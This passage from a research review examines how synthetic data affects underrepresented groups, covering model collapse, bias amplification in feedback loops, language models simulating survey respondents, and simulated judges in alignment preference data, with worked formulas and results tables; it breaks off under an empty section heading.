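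Gerstgrasser and colleagues found something similar when they trained variational autoencoders on celebrity photographs. In this experiment, the error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied by gender but no longer had details such as glasses and accessories. The researchers didn't count demographic groups, so the result shows only that common variation can survive while less common variation disappears.

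Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, are more pessimistic about keeping a fixed set of real data. They kept all 70,000 real photographs in the FFHQ dataset and added a growing pool of synthetic faces from earlier generations, much as in the accumulation experiments. Quality and variety still declined, though more slowly than with synthetic faces alone. The experiment ran for too few generations to show whether the decline would eventually level off. Still, the proof for linear regression assumes a model of the right form whose only errors come from random noise, while these face generators also added cross-hatched marks that grew stronger with each generation.

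Later theory supports both sides. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies data that follow a bell curve and gives a sharp condition under which accumulation prevents collapse, even when the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work showing that accumulation needs further mathematical conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model got steadily worse when only 10% of each round's data was new and real. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues treat any bounded error as avoiding it, even if the model is worse than it was at the start.

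New real data in each round helps most, especially if the developer gives it extra weight. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that weighting works much better than pooling real and synthetic data. With equal amounts of both, the best weight is related to the golden ratio, and for estimating an average, real data should get about 62% of the weight. The variance then settles at 62% of what each round's real data would give alone, compared with 67% for pooling. The synthetic data helps because it carries over information from real data in earlier rounds. This would help group B only if the new real data included group B patients.

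Nearly all of this theory concerns average error, or the centre and width of a whole distribution. It doesn't guarantee anything for a small group, because average error can be small even when a model loses that group. An exception is *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), which uses measurements from one generation to forecast the chance that a rare kind of case will fall below a chosen fraction of its original share within a set number of generations. A developer who adds synthetic members of a scarce group would need this kind of forecast.

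### Choosing the better-looking samples

Developers often favor the most convincing synthetic examples, either by selecting them by hand or by adjusting the generator to produce more typical ones. Alemohammad and colleagues represent this adjustment with a number, $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 1, the generator draws from everything it has learned, and lower values keep it closer to the most typical cases.

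For data that follow a bell curve, each generation's variance is $\lambda$ times the previous generation's, even if the developer generates unlimited samples. Suppose a small group is the 1% of patients with the highest readings on some test. With $\lambda = 0.8$, only about 1 patient in 215 has such a reading after one generation, and about 1 in 40,000 after five, though every remaining record can look realistic.

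Alemohammad and colleagues measured quality by precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and variety by recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator produces. When models learned only from the previous generation's output, without selection, both scores fell. With selection, at $\lambda = 0.7$ for faces and 0.5 for handwritten digits, quality held up but variety fell faster than it did without selection. In another digit run at $\lambda = 0.8$, the tenth generation produced legible digits but practically one version of each.

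Many medical image generators select more strongly than this. In a diffusion model, $\lambda$ is $1/w$, where $w$ is the strength of the condition in the formula from the previous section. Medical imaging commonly uses a $w$ of about 7, which gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.14. A second generator trained on images made at this setting would start with much less variety than the real patients had, even though one round is not yet a loop.

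Adding enough new real data in every generation prevented the decline. In simulations with bell curves, a moderate amount of synthetic data even improved the models, and the tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data was highest when real data was scarce. Stronger selection lowered the tolerable amount of synthetic data. These scores describe the images as a whole and weren't broken down by group.

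Automatic filters can do the same damage as selection by hand. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers institutions that can't share their raw data and judge synthetic samples by how closely they resemble their own data. A hospital that has treated few group B patients may reject realistic examples of group B because they don't resemble its other patients. Qiao and colleagues prove that such filtering speeds up collapse. The data lost less variety when they combined information from several institutions into a shared reference, without exchanging the records.

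### Chains of generators and classifiers

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tracked groups directly in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. They trained each generator on images from the previous generator, and each classifier on the new generator's images, labelled by the previous classifier. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifiers predicted whether people had labelled a face attractive, and the groups were men and women.

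In under ten generations, accuracy fell by 15% and men, the smaller group in CelebA, disappeared from the generated faces. Men make up about 42% of the photographs in CelebA. Chance alone would hardly ever remove such a large group so quickly, so the generator's systematic errors must have been the main cause.

The accuracy result is less informative. The first generator had already produced far too many faces of one class, so the classifiers started at no more than about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common answers. The plotted accuracies fall from about 60% to 48%, so the 15% is probably a relative fall. The group shares also depend on another classifier's labels for 1,000 images from each generation, and those labels become doubtful once the faces have badly deteriorated.

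Other datasets collapsed differently. With handwritten digits coloured to create two groups, every image came to resemble an 8. The class containing the 8 took over, while the balance between the groups hardly changed. With coloured photographs of house numbers, the majority group's favoured class grew to about 60% of the data. Faces from FairFace, a collection with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups, deteriorated badly, although the paper describes their class and group balance as stable. It also reports that the first generator produced too few people from six of the seven groups, so the stable balance may refer to a broader grouping.

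A developer who tests each model only against the previous model's labels could miss all of this. When Wyllie and colleagues chained only the classifiers and scored each one this way, accuracy was nearly 100% and the groups' error rates were almost equal. Against real labels, accuracy on the coloured digits and house numbers had fallen by 10% to 15% over 40 generations.

Their remedy, STAR, is meant to rebalance each training batch. Suppose a batch holds 100 images, divided into four cells by group and label. STAR draws a pool of 125 images and takes up to 25 from each cell. If the pool contains only 5 from the scarcest cell, STAR takes all 5 and fills the other 20 places at random from the remaining images, most of which will belong to the majority. The next generator trains on a slightly more balanced batch, so its output should contain more of the scarce cell.

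On all four datasets, STAR preserved the balance of groups and labels better when used to train the generators than when used to train the classifiers. Using it on the generators also gave fairer results on the coloured digits and CelebA, with some loss of accuracy, but it couldn't keep the CelebA groups equal. On FairFace, large differences between racial groups remained because the generator produced too few members of the smallest combinations for STAR to select. STAR also reuses examples of scarce groups more often than others, and Wyllie and colleagues warn that this could expose those groups to more wrong labels and faster collapse.

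Making half of the training data real slowed the collapse considerably. Those experiments also simulated people leaving the dataset when the model treated their group badly, so the real half could become less representative too. In this setup, using STAR on the classifiers worked better for the coloured digits than using it on the generators, because fairer classifiers kept the scarce group from leaving.

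### Loops that stay stable

When models are trained on labels from earlier models, bias doesn't always grow without limit. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) studies systems in which people label some of the new data and the current model labels the rest. In its example, two thirds of the women in a set of photographs of female health workers are nurses, one third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always chooses the likelier answer will label every new photograph "nurse". If there are as many new photographs as old ones, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that chooses "nurse" at random two thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%, although it mislabels more photographs.

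Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias can never move further from its original value than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

where people label $m$ new examples in each round, the model labels $k$, and $\delta$ is the most that a model's bias can differ from the bias of its training data. If the model labels 80% of new examples and $\delta$ is 1 point, the limit is 5 points. With no new human labels, $m$ is zero and the formula gives no limit.

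Their first test stayed well within its limit. It used a set of small pictures, half of which showed dogs. After about 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Overall accuracy improved as the dataset grew.

Gender labels in photographs of activities were much less stable. For activities in which women predominated, they made up 70% of the people in the data, but the first model predicted women 90% of the time. With $\delta$ at about 20 points, the formula allows a rise of 40 points even if people label half of the new data, which would take the share past 100%. After 16 rounds, the model predicted women 95% of the time when people supplied half of the labels and 97% when they supplied a fifth. For activities in which men predominated, the predictions also became more male.

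The method used to choose a language model's words affects how quickly it degrades over repeated training. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling from the likelier words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The beam search increase exceeded the theoretical limit because beam search doesn't meet the proof's conditions. Shumailov and colleagues also used beam search, which may have made their language models collapse faster than random sampling would have. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error grew faster when they set their models to favour likelier words.

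Taori and Hashimoto reduced the count from 5.7 to 0.8 by deliberately overfitting the beam-search model to its training data. But the model's text became less coherent, and the model repeated memorised training text 25% of the time instead of 11%.

The guarantee also assumes that the photographs always come from the real world and that a model supplies only some of the labels, so it doesn't cover models that generate the photographs too. Even a stable loop preserves the original imbalance. If the first dataset contained too few female doctors, a perfectly faithful model would reproduce that shortage.

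### Bias in generated biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) report in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that bias in language models grows before general quality falls. A developer who checks only general quality may therefore notice the bias too late. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and 27,752 real biographies divided equally among 28 professions.

After training the model on the real biographies, the researchers had it write new ones in two ways. In the seeded runs, it continued from the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, so about half of the text was human-written. In the few-shot runs, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples. For each method, in one series they kept training the same model on its own latest output. In another, they restarted from the same initial model each round, so only the text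 carried over.

The researchers then gave each model real biographies and tested whether it could choose the right profession from two options. Their equal opportunity gap score averages the squared differences between men's and women's true positive rates across professions, so it isn't in percentage points. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. After training on the real biographies alone, the gap score was 13.2, the MMLU score was 42.1% and accuracy on professions was 80.1%.

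| Training on synthetic biographies | Gap score, round 1 | Gap score, round 5 | MMLU, round 1 | MMLU, round 5 | Accuracy on professions, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, seeded | 15.8 | 19.4 | 42.0% | 32.1% | 77.4% |
| Same model, few-shot | 16.4 | 13.5 | 40.6% | 24.6% | 71.7% |
| Restarted, seeded | 17.5 | 17.9 | 42.2% | 39.1% | 78.0% |
| Restarted, few-shot | 16.4 | 18.9 | 41.5% | 37.3% | 81.8% |

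In all four series, the gap score rose by 2.7 to 4.3 in the first round, while MMLU changed by less than 2 points. The models amplified existing differences. In the first series, for example, the gap widened in favour of women among nurses and in favour of men among professors.

The restarted few-shot series shows most clearly how the gap can grow unnoticed. By the fourth round, the gap score had reached 19.7, while accuracy on professions had risen to 83.4% and the MMLU score had fallen by less than 3 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

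By the fifth round of the first series, the damage was visible in MMLU, which had fallen by 10 points. In the few-shot series that kept training the same model, the gap score rose to 18.8 in round 2, then fell to 13.5 as accuracy dropped and MMLU fell to the level of guessing. The gap narrowed partly because the model got worse at the task, as in the earlier cases of levelling down.

Proskurina and colleagues also cite falling perplexity, from 16.1 to 10.6 in the first series, as a sign that the models seemed to be improving, but they measured it on each round's own training data. Synthetic text is often more predictable than human text, so the drop may mean only that the biographies were becoming more uniform. Shumailov and colleagues observed this directly in their own experiments, where later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability. The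 falling perplexity could therefore be an early symptom of collapse, and only a test on human text excluded from training would show whether the models' predictions were improving.

Synthetic text may not have caused the whole rise either. Training on the real biographies had already raised the gap score from 10.3 to 13.2, slightly more than the increase from the first seeded round in the first series. The scores also vary widely between rounds. In the restarted seeded series, the gap score fell from 17.4 to 14.2 between rounds 2 and 3, then rose to 18.3 in round 4, and these changes are as large as the first-round increases. The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that bias can grow before general knowledge declines, but only for gender and occupation in one small model. Proskurina and colleagues note that larger models or better filtering of the synthetic text could give different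 results.

### One round of augmentation or an open loop

A hospital that adds synthetic patients once avoids the repeated training that causes model collapse. Its generator learned from real records, those records remain in the training data, and the hospital can test the finished model on real patients. No later generator learns from the first one's mistakes. The gains in medical imaging came from controlled rounds of this kind, so the research on collapse doesn't contradict them.

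The loop begins when someone trains another generator on the augmented table as if it were real. Group B is then much more exposed to collapse than the table as a whole, because only 100 of its 9,900 rows are real, compared with about half of all 19,800 rows. Balancing the hospital's table reduces group B's real share to 1% in one step. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, where each round added as much data as the original set, the real share would have taken 99 rounds to fall that far.

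Some augmentation methods include a second round of generator training by design. Salarian and colleagues, for instance, filled rare subgroups with synthetic patients and then trained a new generator on the enlarged table. A developer can avoid compounding errors by marking every synthetic row and training each new generator only on the real ones. This is much harder with text and images from the web, where much of the synthetic material is unmarked and nobody decides how much of it enters the next training set.

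## Language models answering surveys in place of underrepresented people

Surveys also underrepresent groups that are small, hard to reach or unlikely to reply, so a national poll may include only a handful of their members. A language model can supply answers for them at almost no cost. Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, report that advocates of simulated respondents hope to save time and money, make data more diverse and protect participants from harm. Simulating respondents is external augmentation, and it helps only if the model's training text portrays the group accurately.

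### Persona prompting and an early success

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) made the best-known early case for simulated respondents in *Out of One, Many*. They used OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 to simulate respondents to a series of large American election surveys. For each real respondent, they wrote a first-person backstory giving race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and a few other traits, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". GPT-3 assigned a probability to each candidate's name, and the researchers counted the likelier one as the simulated person's vote. With newer chat models, researchers usually instruct the model to answer as a person with certain traits. Both methods are forms of persona prompting.

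The backstories are meant to deal with the fact that people who write online aren't typical of the population. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

Taking the backstories from a representative survey corrects their distribution, $P(B)$. But $P(V \mid B)$, the chance that a person with a given backstory votes a certain way, still comes from the model. A researcher can put the correct number of Pacific Islanders in the sample without improving the model's guesses about what Pacific Islanders think.

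Argyle and colleagues compared each simulated vote with the real person's vote. They reported the share that agreed and the tetrachoric correlation, which measures how closely two yes-or-no answers go together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. These are the results for the 2020 election:

| Respondents | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 89% | 0.94 |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 1.00 |
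| White | 89% | 0.94 |
| Black | 94% | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 83% | 0.88 |
| Independents | 53% | 0.02 |

Agreement was higher for Black respondents than for white ones, but the correlation was lower. Most Black voters choose the Democrat, so a model that predicted this for all of them would be right about nearly everyone without identifying any who vote differently. The backstories also included party and ideology, which are almost enough to predict a strong partisan's vote. GPT-3 did little better than chance for independents, although Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find this group hard to predict.

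In another test, the researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's real survey answers and had it predict the twelfth. Answers to different questions were about as strongly associated as in the human data. The researchers recommended using simulated samples to try out questions and hypotheses before a human study, after checking the model on the topic. Their later paper, *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), is largely about how to do such checks.

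### Three errors in a simulated sample

Suppose four members of a small group rate their trust in a clinic and their willingness to go there for a screening test, each from 0 to 10. The table compares their answers with three simulated samples, each with a different fault.

| Sample | Trust | Willingness | Average of each | Standard deviation of each | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 8, 2, 6 | 5 | 2.2 | 0 |
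| Wrong average | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6, 10, 4, 8 | 7 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Too little variation | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong relationship | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.2 | 1 |

A researcher who checked only the averages would accept two of the three faulty samples. The sample with too little variation contains nobody who deeply distrusts the clinic, although a quarter of the real people do. The sample with the wrong relationship suggests that the clinic could fill its screening appointments by winning people's trust, although trust and screening are unrelated in the real group.

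All three errors occur in practice. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) summarises a 2024 comparison by Bisbee and colleagues, in which simulated answers came close to a survey's averages but varied less than real ones. The links between people's traits and their answers often differed from those in the survey, and some were reversed.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a paper since updated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, measured each error separately. They simulated 1,052 American adults and compared the results with the same people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

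| Measure | Real people | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in a question's mean, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Simulated people described only by their demographics held opinions that were three times as consistent with one another as real people's opinions are. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) lists several other studies that found the same excessive consistency.

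The results also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices they have to make: the model, its randomness setting, the amount of demographic detail and the answer format. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) compared 18 models with a large American election survey and found that the models were severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt and gave weak results for subgroups. Without real answers from the group, a researcher cannot know which wording to trust.

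Errors can be largest for the smallest groups. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes results from a test by the data journalist G. Elliott Morris and Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. The simulated answers were off by about 8 percentage points for the main demographic groups, by up to 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump, and by 30 for Pacific Islanders. Part of the 30-point error may be noise in the human poll, which probably reached very few Pacific Islanders.

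### Groups as outsiders see them

People seldom state their race or disability when they write online, and text that does name a group often comes from someone outside it. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) therefore expected models to portray groups as outsiders do. They collected free-text answers from 3,200 people in studies covering 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then prompted four language models with the same identities and used six measures to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or those of people imagining them.

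For a question about what it is like to have the identity in America today, the researchers made 24 comparisons per identity, six for each model. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people rarely mention their own race, so others write much of the text that mentions it. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

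All four models also gave less varied answers than real members of the groups on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards likely text, but that can't be the whole explanation. If 60% of a group hold one view and 40% another, the standard training loss is lowest when the model gives those views probabilities of 60% and 40%, not when it always picks the more common view. Later training towards agreeable answers may matter more, and the researchers suspect it contributed in the two GPT models. Newer models don't always preserve more variety. In Park and colleagues' tests, the older GPT-4o lost little of the spread when prompted with demographics, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30%.

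Two simple remedies helped only partly. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black men, and using names also worked for Black women. When the randomness of GPT-4's word choice was raised, its answers turned into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measured caricature without using human answers. They had GPT-4 write forum comments by a given persona on a given topic, by an unspecified person on that topic, and by the persona on no particular topic. A simulation counts as a caricature if a classifier can tell it apart from the unspecified person's comments and if it also exaggerates the persona. To measure exaggeration, the researchers scored how far each text leaned towards words typical of the persona and away from words typical of the topic. With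 $c$ for that score, they calculated

$$\frac{c(\text{persona on topic}) - c(\text{anyone on topic})}{c(\text{persona, no topic}) - c(\text{anyone on topic})}.$$

On the caricature scale, a non-binary persona's comment about computers scores 0 if it reads like anyone's remarks on computers, and 1 if it reads like a statement about being non-binary that hardly mentions computers. In the forum comments, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest, and broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones. Some real members of a group do bring up their identity, so a high score doesn't prove that they would write differently. Groups with low scores can still be stereotyped. The simulated women scored low, but one enthused about her new vacuum cleaner.

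Caricature can be hard to notice in a single answer. Kapania and colleagues asked 19 qualitative researchers to repeat interviews from their own recent projects, with GPT-4 in the role of a participant. Many were surprised at how closely the early answers matched what real people had told them, but differences emerged over several exchanges. One researcher had GPT-4 simulate a low-income Latina student from Texas who had been admitted to an elite university, then a student with no stated background. GPT-4 gave the student with no stated background an early start on preparing and plenty of family support. The Latina student's story centred on what her community lacked, and left out the strengths that the researcher's real participants had described.

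Another researcher realised that the simulated answers might match her findings so well because she had recruited her participants through social media. Her study, like the model's training text, may have missed people who are rarely online. A simulation can therefore agree with a human study because both leave out the same people. These are the impressions of 19 researchers, most of them academics and many sceptical from the start, but testing simulated answers against existing survey data has the same weakness.

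### Exaggerated differences between groups

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether language models predict survey answers more accurately than a simple table that looks up the most common answer among real people with the same traits. The study used four models, ten questions from the General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. On the American questions, the models at best matched the table. On the international questions, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Larger models did no better. The comparison slightly favored the table, because it draws on thousands of real answers to the same question, and a researcher who resorts to simulation may have none.

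The models also treated identity as far more decisive than it is. People's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their real confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. This fits with the flattening that Wang and colleagues found, because the share of variation that group membership explains is

$$\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + \text{variance within groups}}.$$

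Suppose two equally large groups average 4.9 and 5.1 on some scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. Group membership then explains 1% of the variation in answers. If a model reproduces both averages exactly but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1, group membership explains 50%. The models that Chen and colleagues tested shrank the variation within groups and also enlarged the gaps between groups two to four times. A team that used them to identify the highest-scoring group would have chosen the wrong one in at least half of the cases.

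Other systems have done better at predicting which way groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a purpose-built system that got the direction right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, given a few examples, scored 82.9% and 80.9%. The questions came from survey families the purpose-built system was trained on. On new questions, both Claude models predicted the distribution of answers more accurately than the purpose-built system.

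### What interviews and fine-tuning add

Knowing more about a person than their demographics can help a great deal. Before simulating their participants, Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also filled in surveys, and repeated them two weeks later to show how consistent people are with themselves. The table gives the share of General Social Survey answers that each method predicted correctly:

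| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants, given both | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving the model demographics was barely better than always choosing the most common answer. Interviews helped more, and the model kept much of that improvement when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, still scoring 67.1%. Fine-tuning, or further training on real people's answers, helped most when the model also had each person's history. With demographics alone, the fine-tuned model scored only 62.2%.

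Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much smaller gains. Their simulated "twins" were given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the twins were no more accurate than simulations based on demographics alone, scoring 0.748 against 0.746, while random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of their human counterparts (0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone) and varied too little in 94% of the outcomes. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results.

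A person's history seems to help predict their answers to questions about things it covers, which probably explains why the results differ. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, such as hiring by algorithm. The interviews and surveys also didn't improve predictions of how Park and colleagues' participants played economic games for real money.

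The evidence on disadvantaged groups is also mixed. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income. In Park and colleagues' study, combining interviews and surveys cut the accuracy gap between education levels from 6.9 points to 2.7, but interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. People without a high school degree made up only 2.3% of the sample (about 24 people) instead of the intended 10.6%, and every interview was in English. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that develops such simulations.

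Fine-tuning might help groups that supplied no data. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports better predictions for groups left out of the fine-tuning, and the predicted pattern of disagreement between groups resembled the human one. The omitted groups probably overlap with the ones used in training, since each person has an age, a religion and a region. Relationships between answers are harder to correct. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites a 2026 study by Moon and colleagues in which neither persona prompting nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey.

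### More simulated people or more real ones

Adding simulated respondents reduces random noise but leaves the model's own error in place. If a simulated average is wrong by $b$ however many respondents it uses, and simulated answers have a variance of $s^2$, the expected squared error with $k$ simulated people is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{k}.$$

The average answer from a random sample of $n$ real people has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of real answers. The twins' averages were off by about $0.35\sigma$, so even an unlimited number of twins would be only as accurate as about eight real people ($1/0.35^2 \approx 8$). Peng and colleagues round this to ten. The figure is for the general American population and could be higher or lower for a small group. Ordinary software would still report almost no uncertainty for 10,000 simulated people, the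 same false precision that generated rows give a table.

More computation doesn't remove the error either. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of simulating a national population with GPT 5.4. The quick way was at least as good as the slow one, but both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

Language models may not even be a good guide to whom researchers should recruit. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a model ranked the groups most likely to be missing from a survey after a hurricane in Florida. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.12 with the actual gaps. It ranked Black respondents first, though their share of the sample was within one percentage point of their share of the population.

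Prediction-powered inference can correct a simulated average by using real answers from a small random sample of the group to estimate and remove the model's error. The gain in precision over using the real answers alone depends on $r$, the correlation between simulated and real answers within the group. At best, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction $r^2$. With the twins' correlation of 0.20, that is 4%, so 100 real respondents plus the simulation would give about the same precision as 104 real respondents alone. With a correlation of 0.6, they would match about 156. The twins' figure also includes differences between groups, so the correlation within a single group may well be lower.

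## Synthetic preference data for groups missing from alignment training

Developers can also use simulated people to train a chatbot, and any errors in the simulation then affect the answers real users get. Alignment data are the examples and judgements used to teach an AI model how to behave. Much of this is preference data, which records which of two answers a person, or a model standing in for one, prefers. Some groups supply very few of these judgements, and several research teams have tried to generate the missing ones.

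### From choices to rewards

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Answer X is secular and says that healing takes time, while answer Y offers comfort from religious faith. Suppose a developer asks many people which answer they prefer, and collects similar choices for thousands of other prompts.

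The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$, called its reward. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(X \text{ preferred to } Y) = \frac{e^{r_X}}{e^{r_X} + e^{r_Y}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_X - r_Y = \log\frac{\text{share preferring } X}{\text{share preferring } Y}.$$

If 90% of judges prefer X and 10% prefer Y, the difference in reward is $\log 9$, or 2.2.

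Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, weighted by a number $\beta$, stops the model from drifting too far from its starting point. With only two possible answers, the best solution is

$$\text{odds of } X = \text{starting odds of } X \times \left(\frac{\text{share preferring } X}{\text{share preferring } Y}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

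Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution but trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Several of the experiments below use it.

Suppose that everyone who prefers Y belongs to a religious minority and everyone who prefers X belongs to the majority. The developer adds simulated minority judges until each group supplies half of the judgements. The table shows how often the trained model gives answer X if it started out giving X and Y equally often:

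| Judgements | Share for X | Reward difference | X given, $\beta = 1$ | X given, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 90% majority | 90% | 2.20 | 90% | nearly 100% |
| Balanced, perfect simulation | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced, simulated judges choose X 30% of the time | 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 99.8% |

Even perfect balancing doesn't ensure that either group gets its preferred answer. The reward difference between the two answers is zero, so training doesn't push the model toward either one. If the model started out evenly split, each group gets the answer it wants half the time, but a model that started out giving X nine times in ten would continue to do so. The developer could also have made the reward difference zero without simulation, by counting each real minority judgement nine times.

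In the last row, the dataset is balanced by count but still favors X, the majority's answer. The simulated minority judges side with the majority 30% of the time, which brings the pooled share for X to 65%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the trained model almost never gives the minority's preferred answer. The 30% is an assumption, but the step from a modest preference for X in the data to nearly uniform output follows from the training objective. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this kind of narrowing preference collapse.

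### Model judges in place of people

Researchers first replaced human judges with models to save labour. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, a language model chose which of two answers better followed a written principle. These choices trained the reward model to recognise harmless answers, while human judgements still covered helpfulness. In UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui and colleagues released in 2023, GPT-4 did all the judging. It scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

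Neither project set out to represent missing groups, and each used one model judge for everyone. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such methods shift decisions away from the people who contribute data and toward the model judge and whoever writes its instructions.

In research from 2025 and 2026, models that serve as judges often imitate particular people, and some methods combine them with human judges. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, describe a method in which people judge selected comparisons and a model, given a profile of each person, predicts their judgments on the rest. How well this serves an underrepresented group depends on how accurately the model predicts that group's choices.

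### Who supplies the human judgements

Human preference data come from few people, and until recently most datasets recorded little about them. Zhang and colleagues compare three public collections. HH is an early one from Anthropic, PRISM dates from 2024, and Community Alignment is their own:

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
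| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | none | US, UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |

PRISM's participants were born in 75 countries. They wrote their own prompts, often about values or controversies, and rated answers from 21 language models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, acknowledge that the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and that every participant was an English-speaking online worker. Community Alignment covers four languages besides English, but only five countries.

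Kirk and colleagues also measured how the choice of judges affects everyone else. They repeatedly drew groups of Americans, let each group pick its highest-rated model, and checked how other people had rated that model. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to be worse off. On average ratings alone, the models chosen by 100 white people did at least as well across the population as those chosen by 100 representative people, but they left non-white people worse off.

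Even the best model had only a 45% chance of giving the answer a participant liked most among the four or so they saw, so a perfectly representative panel would still leave many users with a model they wouldn't have chosen.

### Preferences that no answer could reveal

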